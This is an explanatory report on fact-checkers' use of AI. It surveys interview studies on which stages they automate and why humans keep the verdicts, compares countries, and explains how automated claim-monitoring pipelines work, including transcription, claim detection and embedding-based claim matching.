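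When writing, most people used AI for small edits, such as shortening headlines, correcting grammar and polishing English that was not their first language. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees hoped to train a model on published fact-checks so that it could draft new ones, but many others were deeply uncomfortable with AI writing fact-checks.

Relative to what they had said they wanted, fact-checkers had by 2024 accepted AI more for finding claims than for finding evidence. They tolerated mistakes from tools that find claims, but they needed tools that find evidence to be right because otherwise they had to redo the search.

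### What stays with people

All 38 people interviewed by Wolfe and Mitra considered human review of AI-generated material non-negotiable for anything they published. An interviewee told Bozkurt and colleagues that AI alone should not decide what is true or false. The conference study compared the interviews with the AI guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations and found no fundamental discrepancy. According to Fengler, the guidelines stress human oversight and often prohibit producing content automatically. Half of the signatories in the International Fact-Checking Network's 2026 survey had AI guidelines, up from 32% a year earlier.

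The network also asked whether organisations tell readers when AI has played a significant part in producing a check. Of the 130 that answered, 40% said they did, 4.6% said they did not, and 51.5% said the question did not apply to them. This last group presumably thought AI never played a significant part in their checks, even if they used it at earlier stages.

Tip-line chatbots make the division between what fact-checkers hand to AI and what they keep less clear. Several organisations run chatbots that compare a message from the public with their published checks and send back the one that fits. A person reached the verdict, but software matches it to the message. If a reader asks whether half of the homes sold in Scotland went to first-time buyers, the chatbot might reply with a check on the figure for the whole of Britain. That check may be correct for Britain and still give the reader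 a wrong answer about Scotland.

Fact-checkers also keep the conversations with sources. The Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues that evidence for a claim may not exist until someone asks for it. She had written to environmental experts to find out whether a number was realistic. But some organisations told Cuartielles that they used chatbots to find people to consult, though Les Surligneurs, a French organisation that checks legal claims, called this use occasional. One person in Wolfe and Mitra's study worried that a model might suggest a discredited expert.

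There is less evidence that fact-checkers insist on making the final choice of what to check. The interviewees describe people making this choice, but the researchers do not seem to have asked them directly whether they would let software do it. At the Nigerian journalist's organisation, reporters submit claims and he reviews them before work is assigned at a weekly meeting, although he also uses software to find claims. Newtral, a Spanish organisation with its own detection tools, told Cuartielles that the tools forward possible claims and the team decides which to investigate. Newtral and the fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE use AI only for gathering and monitoring, and rely on professionals to recognise disinformation.

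A tool that forwards twenty sentences out of two thousand has already filtered out most of the candidates, and the team picks only from those twenty. Fact-checkers may therefore believe they still do the selection when they do only its last step.

### The reasons, and how well they hold up

Some of the objections concern what AI could do at the time of the interviews and are already out of date. In 2024 the Ukrainian journalist thought that AI might verify images but could not explain something like a misrepresented quotation. Current models can compare a quotation with the full speech, if they have it, and explain what was left out or changed. A Polish fact-checker argued that truth was too complex a concept to code into a machine, because people have debated its definition since the ancient Greeks. But a model, like a human fact-checker, can notice that a minister's figure describes only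 mortgage buyers, not all buyers, without defining truth.

**Accountability** depends less on the quality of the model. A fact-checking organisation has little to offer readers except its reliability, and one of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees said it was "hard for us to come back from a big mistake". Two others said that 90% accuracy was not enough. At that rate, a team that published 20 checks a month would get two of them wrong. At 99%, it would get one wrong every five months, which might well be better than some human teams, but none of these studies measured how often fact-checkers themselves reach a wrong verdict.

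But even if a model made fewer mistakes than people, someone at the organisation would still have to apologise to readers, answer to the accrediting body and risk losing their job, and would want to look at the check first. This is a strong reason for a person to approve the verdict, but a much weaker reason for a person to do all the work leading up to it, because editors already answer for articles they did not write. Wolfe and Mitra make a similar comparison in a grid that separates who produces a piece of work from who verifies it. One of their examples of people verifying people is a manager reviewing a junior employee's work, and a fact-checker reviewing AI-written text differs only in who produced the work.

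AI saves fact-checkers time only if reviewing its output is faster than doing the work themselves. In the winter of 2023–24 it often was not. One interviewee said it was just as quick to find the information without ChatGPT, since the team would double-check everything anyway. Current models can search the web, open the statistics office's table, recalculate the share and link to the pages they used, so a fact-checker saves time by opening the links instead of finding the pages. But models still produce guesses when they lack the information, and a confidently worded guess takes as long to check as a correct answer.

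**Verifiability** requires that readers be able to repeat the check. A fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that readers should be able to follow every step, down to the page of the database. Others avoided paid tools because readers could not use them. Early chatbots did not meet this standard. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees gave up on ChatGPT because it made up sources. AI-powered search engines were still unreliable in 2025. According to the European Digital Media Observatory's *Part of the problem and part of the solution*, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that more than 60% of the search engines' answers were inaccurate.

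Fact-checkers can now avoid much of this problem by citing documents instead of the model. If a model leads a fact-checker to an official table, readers can open the table themselves, and how she found it matters little to them. The problem remains when the check relies on the model's own judgement, for example that a video is synthetic. Warren and colleagues found that people distrusted the percentages that detection tools gave, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. The Spanish organisation Maldita.es told Cuartielles that it could not call something 80% or 90% false.

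A model's written explanation may not help, because it can be poor even when the rating is right. *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the models of that time gave accurate ratings but flawed rationales. That combination is close to useless to a fact-checker, because she publishes the rationale. It would be much less of a problem in monitoring, where she can ignore a bad reason for flagging a sentence that does deserve a check.

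Even a better model also cannot verify a claim by searching if nobody has published the answer yet. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees, who develops AI for fact-checkers, complained that academic tests are retrospective. They use claims that many online articles have already refuted, while fact-checkers meet claims when they are new. When the answer isn't published, somebody has to ask for it, for example by calling a ministry. A model could write the email or even make the call, but an official may be less willing to talk to it, and the fact-checker would still have to judge whether the official was being evasive.

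Legal risk seems a likely reason to keep a person in charge of verdicts, though the evidence is indirect. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, lawsuits affected 20.4% of organisations in 2025, up from 16.4% the year before. The network did not ask whether any of these cases involved AI, or whether fear of lawsuits made organisations more cautious about using it. The most common barrier to AI that organisations named was "ethical or editorial concerns" (54%), which could include legal worries.

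More accurate models would help with only some of the lawsuits. The International Fact-Checking Network described the suits against fact-checkers as often frivolous, and a plaintiff who wants to exhaust a small team can sue over a correct check. To defend itself, the team needs records and a person who can explain how it reached the verdict. Monitoring carries less legal risk because a list of flagged sentences normally stays inside the office. But it raises confidentiality questions if the team sends private tips to an outside company's model. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees used open-source models where possible to keep sensitive investigative material out of other companies' training data.

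Of the reasons fact-checkers keep tasks for themselves, progress in AI affects **enjoyment** least. Hrckova and colleagues found that their interviewees liked deciding whether a claim was true. Filipe Pardal, who runs the Portuguese organisation Polígrafo, told Cuartielles that AI should give fact-checkers more time for investigating, writing and calling people. Staff would still like doing this work if a model became better at it, but they might have less say over whether they keep it. More than a third of organisations cut staff in 2025, and an editor with three people left may hand over to AI work that those people would have preferred to keep.

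Of these four reasons, only enjoyment is very relevant to monitoring, and it favours automation because many fact-checkers find monitoring dull. The other three apply mainly to what an organisation publishes. This is probably why the people Warren and colleagues interviewed were relaxed about claim detection but suspicious of automated verdicts.

### When AI drafts the public correction

X has automated the drafting of corrections more than most fact-checkers would. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears publicly only if contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. In June 2025, X announced AI Note Writers, programs that use language models to draft these notes, but people still rate whether the notes are helpful.

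Many of the 29 people Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed saw advantages in speed and scale from using AI. They thought it could draft notes, find existing fact-checks and combine several contributors' versions into one, so that readers would get some context even when the contributors could not agree on a single note. One interviewee called AI "part of the solution to deal with misinformation at scale". In a small experiment that the researchers cite, people rated combined notes written by AI as more helpful than the best existing ones, which gives this view some support.

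The interviewees' worries came largely from their own work with AI. They expected made-up sources, bias and fluent but misleading text. One who worked in several African regions said platforms' AI is programmed in one part of the world while people everywhere use the platforms, so it misreads questions and takes them out of context. Interviewees wanted AI use to be transparent and supervised by humans, and many thought AI should not publish notes on its own.

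X's volunteers provide some human supervision by rating each note, but the fact-checkers doubted that this was enough. They complained that nobody could see who wrote or rated the notes or what standards those people applied, and that agreement on divisive subjects often came too late or never. Using AI to draft notes faster does not solve the last problem, because if volunteers take two days to agree on a note, saving ten minutes of writing makes little difference.

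Two things limit what these answers can show. The researchers asked about language models that would "soon" be part of Community Notes, and began interviewing before X's announcement, so most participants were probably judging a plan they had not seen in operation. Fact-checkers also have a financial reason to find fault with a cheaper substitute for their work. Meta has replaced its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with a similar notes system, and Meta's fact-checking programme still supplied an average of 34.3% of signatories' revenue in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. The fact-checkers' criticisms could still be right, and they did not dismiss the system. Most wanted volunteers to handle simple, low-stakes claims while professionals investigated the difficult ones.

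Bozkurt and colleagues turned this into a proposal in which users flag posts, AI classifies and assigns them, and fact-checkers receive the complex or high-stakes cases. Volunteers can also refer cases to fact-checkers if they think expert attention is needed. Fact-checkers would still give the verdict on difficult claims, as the interviewees wanted, but the software would determine which claims count as difficult, and therefore much of what fact-checkers check.

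## Do the preferences differ from country to country?

Preferences probably differ from country to country, but there is too little evidence to show by how much. Only one survey compares fact-checkers' needs across groups of countries, and it found few differences. Interview studies have found bigger differences, mostly in how much organisations use AI, but team size and money seem to explain these at least as well as country does.

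### Eastern and Western Europe

In their European survey, Hrckova and colleagues scored 13 problems by multiplying how often each came up by how difficult fact-checkers found it. They compared 12 organisations in Central and Eastern Europe with 10 in Western Europe, and most scores were similar. Eastern fact-checkers felt more need for help searching existing fact-checks, both their own and other organisations'. Western fact-checkers felt more need for alerts about messaging apps such as WhatsApp and for help finding manipulated images.

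Of these tasks, only the alerts belong to monitoring. Searching existing checks is claim matching (linking a new claim to one already checked), and spotting manipulated images is part of verification. Hrckova and colleagues describe no regional difference in the questionnaire's other monitoring problem, filtering material from monitored outlets. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that Eastern Europeans care less about monitoring in general.

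Hrckova and colleagues offer two explanations for the Eastern result. Google's search engine for published fact-checks covers the larger languages better, and false claims tend to travel from west to east. One interviewee said Russian trolls go through countries such as Germany because Poles do not like Russian sources. Eastern teams therefore look at Western checks first, and Western teams seem to have less reason to look at Eastern ones. This difference may have shrunk since 2022, because AI models can now translate a German or French article in seconds.

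They attribute the Western result to staffing. Eastern teams have fewer people, so they concentrate on text and Facebook, while Western teams can also cover images and other platforms. If that is right, the scores understate what Eastern teams might like. A team that never looks at Telegram is unlikely to notice the lack of Telegram alerts, but might be very glad to have software that monitored the platform.

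### Sorting the same organisations by language and size

Hrckova and colleagues also compared twelve organisations from countries with low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets, with ten from countries with high-resource languages. Teams working in languages such as Hungarian, Slovak or Czech had more trouble searching existing checks and finding other versions of a claim. The need for help was greatest among speakers of Ugro-Finnic languages, the smallest group, who must be from Hungary and Estonia given the countries surveyed.

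However, the language split almost certainly produces the same two groups as the regional split. The group sizes match, at 12 and 10, and all the Western countries on the list mainly use Germanic or Romance languages, which Hrckova and colleagues count as high-resource. The Eastern countries all use Slavic or Ugro-Finnic languages, which they count as low-resource, except Latvia and Lithuania, whose Baltic languages belong to neither family. The survey therefore cannot show whether Eastern teams have more difficulty searching for old checks because of their language or because of something else about Eastern Europe.

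The boundary between the language groups is also doubtful. Hrckova and colleagues write that their result agrees with the Nordic report by Dierickx and colleagues, which called for tools adapted to Nordic languages. But Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are Germanic, and Denmark counts as a high-resource country in the survey.

The third split was by size. Nine organisations had fewer than 10 employees, six had 10 to 49, three had 50 to 249 and three had 250 or more. The largest found three things harder than the others did:

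- analysing images and videos;
- monitoring messaging apps; and
- finding other versions of a claim.

Hrckova and colleagues again conclude that smaller teams neglect these tasks because they lack staff, although the tasks matter to them too. But the questionnaire asked "How big is your institution?", so a fact-checking desk of five inside a national broadcaster counts as large. An institution can be much larger than its fact-checking team. Cazzamatta (2025), in *Fact‐Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, lists the size of the fact-checking teams at four international news agencies: 150 people at Agence France-Presse (AFP), 32 at Reuters, 30 at the German agency dpa and only nine at the Spanish agency EFE.

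The survey's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It had 24 respondents from 21 organisations, but the regional groups contain 22 organisations. Hrckova and colleagues report 20 countries but name 18. They do not explain these discrepancies, which matter because a single answer can change the result in a group of ten.

Suppose ten Western respondents rate the difficulty of a task at 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, or 3.5. If the task comes up about once a day, which counts as 5, its score is 5 × 3.5 = 17.5. If one respondent had answered 4 instead of 3, the median would be 4 and the score 20. If one had answered 3 instead of 4, the median would be 3 and the score 15.

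The median for the three large institutions is even more fragile, because it is just the middle person's answer. Ratings of 2, 3 and 5 give a median of 3 and, for a daily task, a score of 15. If the middle person had answered 5, the score would be 25.

The survey reached most of Europe's accredited organisations, so chance in choosing the sample matters less than usual. But at least 18 of the 21 organisations had only one respondent, and a colleague might have answered differently. With 13 problems and three ways of splitting the sample, a few gaps would appear even if all the groups had identical needs. Hrckova and colleagues report no statistical test of the differences.

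### The Nordic countries

Dierickx and colleagues (2022) looked for anything specific to the Nordic countries. They interviewed 14 Nordic fact-checkers and journalists and five from elsewhere, and saw no differences in the tools the two groups used. But five interviews can reveal only large differences. If one in five fact-checkers outside the region had a need that nobody in the region shared, five chosen at random would all lack it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These five were not chosen at random, since all of them took part in the European Digital Media Observatory, a network the Nordic consortium also belongs to.

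A later article, *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024), did find differences within the region. It reused the 14 Nordic interviews from 2022 and added six about generative AI from the winter of 2023–24. The researchers spoke to 17 people in all, from one organisation in each country.

- Norwegians used ChatGPT to write code, analyse data and make charts, and their organisation, Faktisk, already had automated workflows for monitoring and for collecting data from websites.
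- The Danish organisation, TjekDet, did not allow generative AI for gathering evidence. Its staff used ChatGPT mainly to translate emails and improve their writing.
- In Finland, a fact-checker had found nothing for which generative AI was useful, except occasionally to track down a source.
- In Sweden, staff barely used it, partly because they knew little about it and partly because they doubted that it worked.

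Fact-checkers at both of the larger organisations were interested in automated monitoring. One Norwegian suggested that software could run everybody's search terms and collect the interesting results in one place. A Dane thought AI could scan the media for statements by public figures and pick out the ones that might be false. The only outright objection also came from a Norwegian fact-checker, who said, "I'm pretty much against automation because it takes away my job."

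The study covered one organisation per country, so a "Danish" attitude here is the policy of one newsroom. Team size explains part of the pattern. The Finnish and Swedish organisations each had three fact-checkers, while Faktisk in Norway and TjekDet in Denmark had between 10 and 15. A Finnish interviewee said the team lacked the resources to adopt automated tools. But Faktisk and TjekDet differ despite their similar size. Faktisk employs a developer and several trained programmers, while TjekDet puts critical analysis ahead of technical methods. The evidence on generative AI is also slight, because the six later interviews lasted 44 minutes in total.

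### Five Mediterranean countries

Cuartielles's 2024 interviews covered 19 of the 21 organisations that qualified for the study in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece, which makes it possible to look at several organisations in the same country. The table counts the organisations that employ engineers to develop fact-checking tools and those that listed an AI tool for watching media, following trends or collecting claims from the public.

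| Country | Organisations | Fact-checking staff at each | Employ engineers | Use AI for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 4 to 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Italy | 3 | 2 to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 6 | 4 to 24 | 4 | 5 |
| Portugal | 2 | 3 to 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Greece | 4 | 4 to 10 | 3 | 0 |

Five of the six Spanish organisations use AI for monitoring, but none of the seven in Italy and Greece do. This difference may reflect team size, which separates users from non-users almost as clearly as country does. Seven of the eight organisations that use AI for monitoring have at least seven fact-checkers, compared with only two of the other eleven, and Spain has more large teams than Italy or Greece.

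Engineers matter as well. All seven organisations that had developed their own AI tools employed engineers, and none of the ten without engineers had built one. But engineers do not always work on monitoring. The Greek organisation Check4Facts's tool reviews a finished fact-check and suggests additional sources. Another Greek team, FactReview, tried to create a chatbot for detecting disinformation and distributing fact-checks, but stopped because it ran out of money.

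The table shows what organisations use, not what they want, as FactReview's abandoned chatbot illustrates. Cuartielles asked organisations what they used AI for, why, how well prepared they felt, and what advantages and drawbacks they saw. EFE Verifica in Spain and Polígrafo in Portugal told Cuartielles they were developing their own AI tools, although both already used commercial ones.

### Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom

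Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu (2025), in *AI-Generated Misinformation*, found notable differences between Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom in the topics and targets of AI-generated misinformation, and in the methods fact-checkers used to detect it. They analysed 136 published checks from 2023 and 2024 and interviewed 13 experts. The differences do not concern which stages fact-checkers want automated.

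The researchers did not ask which stages people wanted to automate, but their results suggest one reason the answers might differ. A team that sees a lot of cloned voices presumably has more use for audio detection than a team that mostly checks politicians' statistics. The study had only thirteen interviews across three countries, or about four per country, so even differences in the interviewees' working methods may reflect the practices of a few newsrooms.

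### Latin America, Africa and Asia

Hrckova and colleagues found only minor differences between their results and earlier findings from other regions where English is not the main language, and thought their recommendations would apply widely. They also called for more research in Asia and Africa, which is fair, because the studies from outside Europe mostly cover what organisations do with AI, and none of those below ranks the stages by how much fact-checkers want them automated.

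Monitoring is prominent in Latin America. Canavilhas and Ito (2025), in *On Fact-Checking Service*, interviewed people at four organisations, in Argentina, Brazil, Spain and Portugal. Chequeado, the Argentine organisation, has a team of 40 and developed Chequeabot, which transcribes audio and video, finds sentences to check and watches several social networks. Chequeado states that half of its checks of leaders' statements in 2020 came from phrases the software had found. According to Hrckova and colleagues, fact-checkers in Latin America and the Balkans also commonly share tips through mailing lists, regional forums and WhatsApp groups, while small organisations in Central Europe do not.

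African organisations also monitor with AI where they can get the tools. Full Fact (2024) reported that 15 of them used its software that year, seven of them to monitor elections. These figures come from the software's developer, and Google's charity supported its development, so they reflect availability at least as much as preference.

The Asian evidence comes from LIRNEasia, a research organisation that interviewed fact-checkers about AI. In *Exploring AI in Fact-Checking*, Galpaya, Jayasinghe and colleagues write that fact-checkers often notice a false story only after it has gone viral, and that tools could help find such stories before they do harm. This seems to support automating the monitoring stage, although one fact-checker they quote wanted AI to speed up the whole process. They do not say how many people they asked about AI, and LIRNEasia was testing a fact-checking tool of its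 own at the time.

In some countries, the bigger obstacle is a lack of evidence. allAfrica's *Behind the Facts 2025* describes fact-checkers in Ethiopia and Sudan whose main difficulty is finding reliable information, because governments restrict public data. They rely on international datasets, local contacts and geolocation tools instead. Better monitoring would mostly bring these teams more claims that they cannot check. Software for finding evidence would help only a little, since it cannot retrieve data that a government does not release. Galpaya and colleagues similarly report that machine-readable open data are scarce in poorer countries generally.

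In Brazil, the volunteers who run Aletheia first automated the search for evidence. Their chatbot searches the official gazettes in which cities publish laws, tenders and appointments, and in 2025 they were still planning a system for monitoring disinformation. Aletheia and Chequeado differ in purpose at least as much as in country. Aletheia wants members of the public to be able to carry out a whole fact-check themselves, so it makes sense that it began with a tool for looking things up. Chequeado is a newsroom that publishes every day, so it has more use for a steady supply of claims.

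Of the preferences in these studies, the wish to have people decide the verdict varies least from country to country. One of Aletheia's founders told Canavilhas and Ito that a human must always make the decision, and Chequeado said that people always do the actual fact-checking. A fact-checker quoted by Galpaya and colleagues called AI an ally that would not replace people. Nordic and Mediterranean interviewees took the same view.

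### What could cause a difference

Several things that vary between countries could affect what fact-checkers want, and the existing studies seldom separate them.

Language is the most obvious possible reason for differences between countries. Organisations that share a language can share tools, even on different continents. Cuartielles found that Verificat, in Spain, transcribes speech with software from Chequeado, and that Polígrafo uses software from the Brazilian organisation Aos Fatos for the same purpose. Estonian fact-checkers have no such partner abroad. But the effect of language is hard to separate from that of money, because a tool for Estonian may cost as much to develop as one for Spanish and will have far fewer users. Fact-checkers who work in widely spoken languages also have complaints. The French team 20 Minutes Fake Off told Cuartielles that many AI systems learn mainly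 from English data, which may make them less precise in other languages.

Team size and funding are also separate factors, although studies often treat them as one. A small team has less time to watch the news, which should make it keener on automated monitoring, but it also has less time to learn new software, and whether it can try any depends on its funding. Chequeado, Full Fact and Africa Check, which are on three different continents and are among the organisations best known for automated monitoring, shared a $2 million grant in 2019 to introduce AI. *Artificial intelligence in Hispanic verifiers of the IFCN network* reports that Spanish and Latin American organisations used AI unevenly, and that developing their own tools depended on resources and specialist staff.

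Funders can also shape demand. *Fostering Artificial Intelligence to Face Misinformation*, which includes seven interviews at five Brazilian sites, found that the technology industry supported much of the automation there and that technologists had gained influence over journalism as a result. If a funder pays for claim detection, a survey of tools in use will include it even if the staff would have preferred something else.

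The platforms people use and fact-checkers' contracts with them affect what a team needs to watch. All four news agencies in Cazzamatta's study worked for Meta, and in 2022 between 90% and 100% of the checks at every agency except dpa concerned online rumours. Reuters and Full Fact are both British, but a tool that follows politicians from studio to studio would be much more useful to Full Fact. Polígrafo had a contract to check 50 items a month for Meta, whose software supplied candidates. Central European fact-checkers found Meta's queue less relevant to Slavic languages, and some created fake profiles that followed suspicious pages so that Facebook would recommend more like them. They need a better monitoring tool partly because Meta's serves them poorly.

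There is very little evidence on political danger. Some fact-checkers elsewhere have reported physical attacks, but the Central Europeans interviewed by Hrckova and colleagues had not experienced any. A threatened team might prefer software to do the monitoring, so that staff don't have to join hostile groups under their own names. Or it might avoid such software, because the police could seize the large files it would keep on politicians and their supporters. None of these studies asked fact-checkers how danger affects their preferences.

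### What a sound comparison would need

To find out whether preferences differ by country, researchers would have to ask all fact-checkers the same question, such as which stage they would automate first. They would also have to give everyone the same list of stages, and either include selection in monitoring for everyone or leave it out for everyone. They would need several organisations in each country, and details of each one's size, budget, language and platforms, so that they could compare a small Polish team with a small French one.

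No study I know of asks several organisations in each country the same questions about what they want automated and compares teams of the same size across regions. Hrckova and colleagues gave everybody the same questionnaire, but they had roughly one organisation per country and did not match teams by size. Cuartielles covered five countries well but asked about use rather than preferences. The Nordic study had one newsroom per country. Combining the interview studies would not help, because each asked different questions. Micallef and colleagues interviewed barely more than one person per country, so they could hardly tell a national preference from a personal one.

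The International Fact-Checking Network is in the best position to collect better data. Its yearly survey already covers 71 countries, and the network could add a question about which stage fact-checkers most want to automate, with monitoring and selection as separate options. The survey would still include only about two organisations per country, so the results would be better suited to comparing regions, or small teams with large ones.

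## How does an automated monitoring system work?

An automated monitoring system is a chain of programs that collects material from chosen sources, turns it into text, picks out checkable claims, groups repeats of the same claim, matches claims to published fact-checks, ranks the unmatched ones and alerts a person. Each program works on the output of the previous one, so a claim lost at one step is rarely recovered later.

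Suppose the housing minister who overstated first-time buyers' share of home sales takes part in a two-hour television debate a few weeks after the team published its check. The team's software monitors the debate and a day of social media posts. The table gives invented counts for each step, based on 30% of claims being checkable, the share in Full Fact's slides about its own tools, *Bad information ruins lives* (2021).

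| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | A list of channels, pages and search terms | One two-hour recording and 5,000 posts |
| Turning into text | The recording and the posts | 15,000 sentences, 1,200 of them from the debate |
| Detecting claims | 15,000 sentences | 6,000 claims, 1,800 of them checkable |
| Grouping and matching | 1,800 checkable claims | 1,100 groups, 12 of which match a published check |
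| Ranking | The 1,088 groups without a match | The same groups in order, with the top 30 on the first page |
| Alerting | 12 matches and 30 new claims | 42 items for a person to look at |

### Collecting the material

Most collection software is simple. It records broadcasts, copies the text of web pages, and collects social media posts through whatever access the platforms allow. In 2022 Full Fact scraped websites with a free programming library, according to *State of the art in fact-checking technology*, a survey of available tools by Lindén, Dang-Nguyen and colleagues (2022) for the Nordic consortium.

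A scraper follows fixed instructions, so it can stop working when a site changes its layout. A browsing agent, a language model that operates a web browser by itself, can usually cope with the new layout and can follow a link from a post to the video it quotes. But the agent costs more per page and may take a different route each day, which makes it hard for the team to know what it covered.

Members of the public also supply material. Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work*, interviewed 24 people, mostly engineers, researchers and managers, at 20 fact-checking organisations. One said that messages to a tip line drew the team's attention to provincial media it did not regularly follow.

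The system should store each item with its source, account and time of publication, because the ranking step needs all three. Later programs cannot detect a gap in the collection, so if the recording of the debate fails for ten minutes, the system loses about 100 sentences and the rest of the chain runs as normal.

### Known repeat spreaders or the whole stream?

Whoever builds a monitoring system has to decide whether it watches a list of accounts that have spread false claims before or all public posts. The list is much easier to work with because a larger share of its posts deserve attention.

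Suppose the 800 pages on a team's list publish 4,000 posts a day, 200 of which contain a claim worth checking. The country's whole public stream has five million posts a day, 2,000 of which contain such a claim. In both cases, the team's software finds 80% of the posts worth checking and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On the list, it flags 160 posts correctly and 76 wrongly, so about two flags in three are right. On the whole stream, it flags 1,600 posts correctly and almost 100,000 wrongly, so about one flag in sixty is right.

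A list also gives early warning with little effort. If an account has a long record of false claims, its new post can go to a person before anybody has shared it. But the list contains only accounts that the team already knows about, so a false story from a new account, or from a celebrity who has never posted about vaccines before, will not appear until a listed page repeats it. If the team drew up the list mainly from its checks on one party, the system will also keep finding claims by that party.

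Searching the wider stream for keywords is a compromise, but the keywords go out of date. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees complained that commercial monitoring tools suit brands such as McDonald's, whose keywords stay the same, but fact-checkers need to find new keywords as stories change.

A team can combine the approaches. It processes everything from its list, and searches the wider stream only for repeats of claims it has already checked and for words that suddenly become common. In the example, 4,000 of the 5,000 posts came from listed pages and the other 1,000 came from a search for words used in the debate.

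### Turning speech and images into text

For a debate, speech recognition software produces a transcript with the time of each word, and diarisation software works out who is speaking when. Other software then splits the transcript into sentences. For posts, the system extracts text from images and transcribes the sound of videos. Newer AI models can process a picture and its caption together. This matters for memes because, as one of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees pointed out, the words and the picture may each be harmless but misleading in combination.

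Speech recognition does much better on clean recordings than on conversation. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites a word error rate of under 3% for one widely used system on audiobooks, and about 18% for a 2020 collection of podcasts. The podcast figure comes from older software, so the gap has probably narrowed.

The type of error matters more than the average error rate. Suppose the minister says "fifty per cent" and the transcript has "fifteen per cent". That is one wrong word in about 18,000, but the claim no longer matches the team's published check, and a person who sees it in a list may think it too modest to check. If diarisation attributes the sentence to the minister's opponent, a fact-checker who searches for claims by ministers will not find it. Interruptions make this more likely because two people talk at once. Chun and colleagues also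 note that the software's confidence scores do not reliably show where the transcript is wrong.

A transcript also loses tone. When the opponent says sarcastically, "Oh yes, half of all homes go to first-time buyers," the text reads as if a second politician were making the same claim.

A language model can repair many transcription errors from context, but this is risky in fact-checking. If a minister mistakenly promises fifteen million new homes instead of 1.5 million, the model may change the figure to 1.5 million and remove the mistake that the team would want to check. The safest remedy is to link every sentence to the original recording. Chun and colleagues recommend storing the start and end of each passage in seconds, so that a person can play it.

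### Detecting checkable claims

Older systems use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into fixed categories. ClaimBuster has three categories: factual claims worth checking, unimportant factual claims, and sentences that make no factual claim. Full Fact's slides describe ten labels. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) reports that Full Fact's software distinguished several types of claim during a general election, including predictions, personal beliefs and claims with numbers.

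Some software scores each sentence and puts the highest first, instead of sorting sentences into categories. Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking*, illustrate the difference between checkable and worth checking with the sentence "my friend had a coffee this morning for breakfast", which somebody could check but nobody needs to. In their example, the detection step passes on everything checkable and the ranking step judges importance. Many systems make both judgements at once.

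Both methods depend on examples, and good ones are hard to get. Past fact-checks show which claims a team chose, but teams lack the time to check many deserving claims, so an unchecked sentence is not a reliable example of an unimportant one. Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield also write in *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* that fact-checkers tend to check parties in power more than those in opposition. A classifier trained on old checks could learn this pattern and apply it to a newly elected government's opponents, whom the team may want to watch more closely. Full Fact asked its supporters to label hundreds of thousands of claims, but Lindén and colleagues report that the labels were noisy. One or two fact-checkers could settle a case that took about 20 members of the public.

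Large language models need fewer labelled examples, or none, because a fact-checker can describe in ordinary words what to look for. They can also work on a whole conversation, whereas many classifiers take one sentence at a time. Suppose a presenter in a debate asks, "What share of last year's sales went to first-time buyers?" and the minister answers, "Half. Easily half." A classifier given only "Half" will discard it. A language model can combine the question and the answer into "Half of the homes sold last year went to first-time buyers". Researchers call this decontextualisation, because the new sentence makes sense without its context.

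Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the model adds "in England" because the debate was mostly about England, the team may check a claim the minister did not make. A well-designed system therefore shows the original words beside the rewritten sentence.

Running a large language model on every sentence is expensive, so a builder may first use a cheaper classifier to discard obvious non-claims and then run the language model on the rest. The classifier has to be lenient, because any claim it discards never reaches the language model. Zeng and colleagues describe one system whose developers mainly aimed to miss as few claims as possible, even if that meant some false alarms.

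### Grouping and matching

By this point the software has 1,800 checkable claims, many of them the same claim in different words. One post says that every second home goes to a first-time buyer, another puts "1 in 2" over a photograph of a young couple, and forty more copy the minister's words. The software groups these posts so that a person sees them as one item, then matches each group against the archive of published checks.

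Software does most of this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings often have about a thousand numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the minister's sentence is (0.8, 0.6) and the claim in the archived check is (0.6, 0.8). Both have a length of 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If a claim about hospital waiting lists is (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the minister's sentence is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

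General-purpose embeddings do not always group claims the way fact-checkers need. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) describe a standard model that split versions of one claim into three groups, partly because some said "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and partly because some were in Spanish or English and others in Serbo-Croatian. They trained the model further on 28,000 pairs of claims that the same fact-check could settle. This training moves the embeddings of paired claims closer together and away from those of other claims.

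Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga measured distance as one minus the similarity. After the extra training, the average distance between claims in a matching pair fell from 0.22 to 0.20, while the average for pairs that needed different checks rose from 0.42 to 0.52. The wider gap makes it easier to choose a cut-off distance. The grouping program starts with every claim in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than the cut-off.

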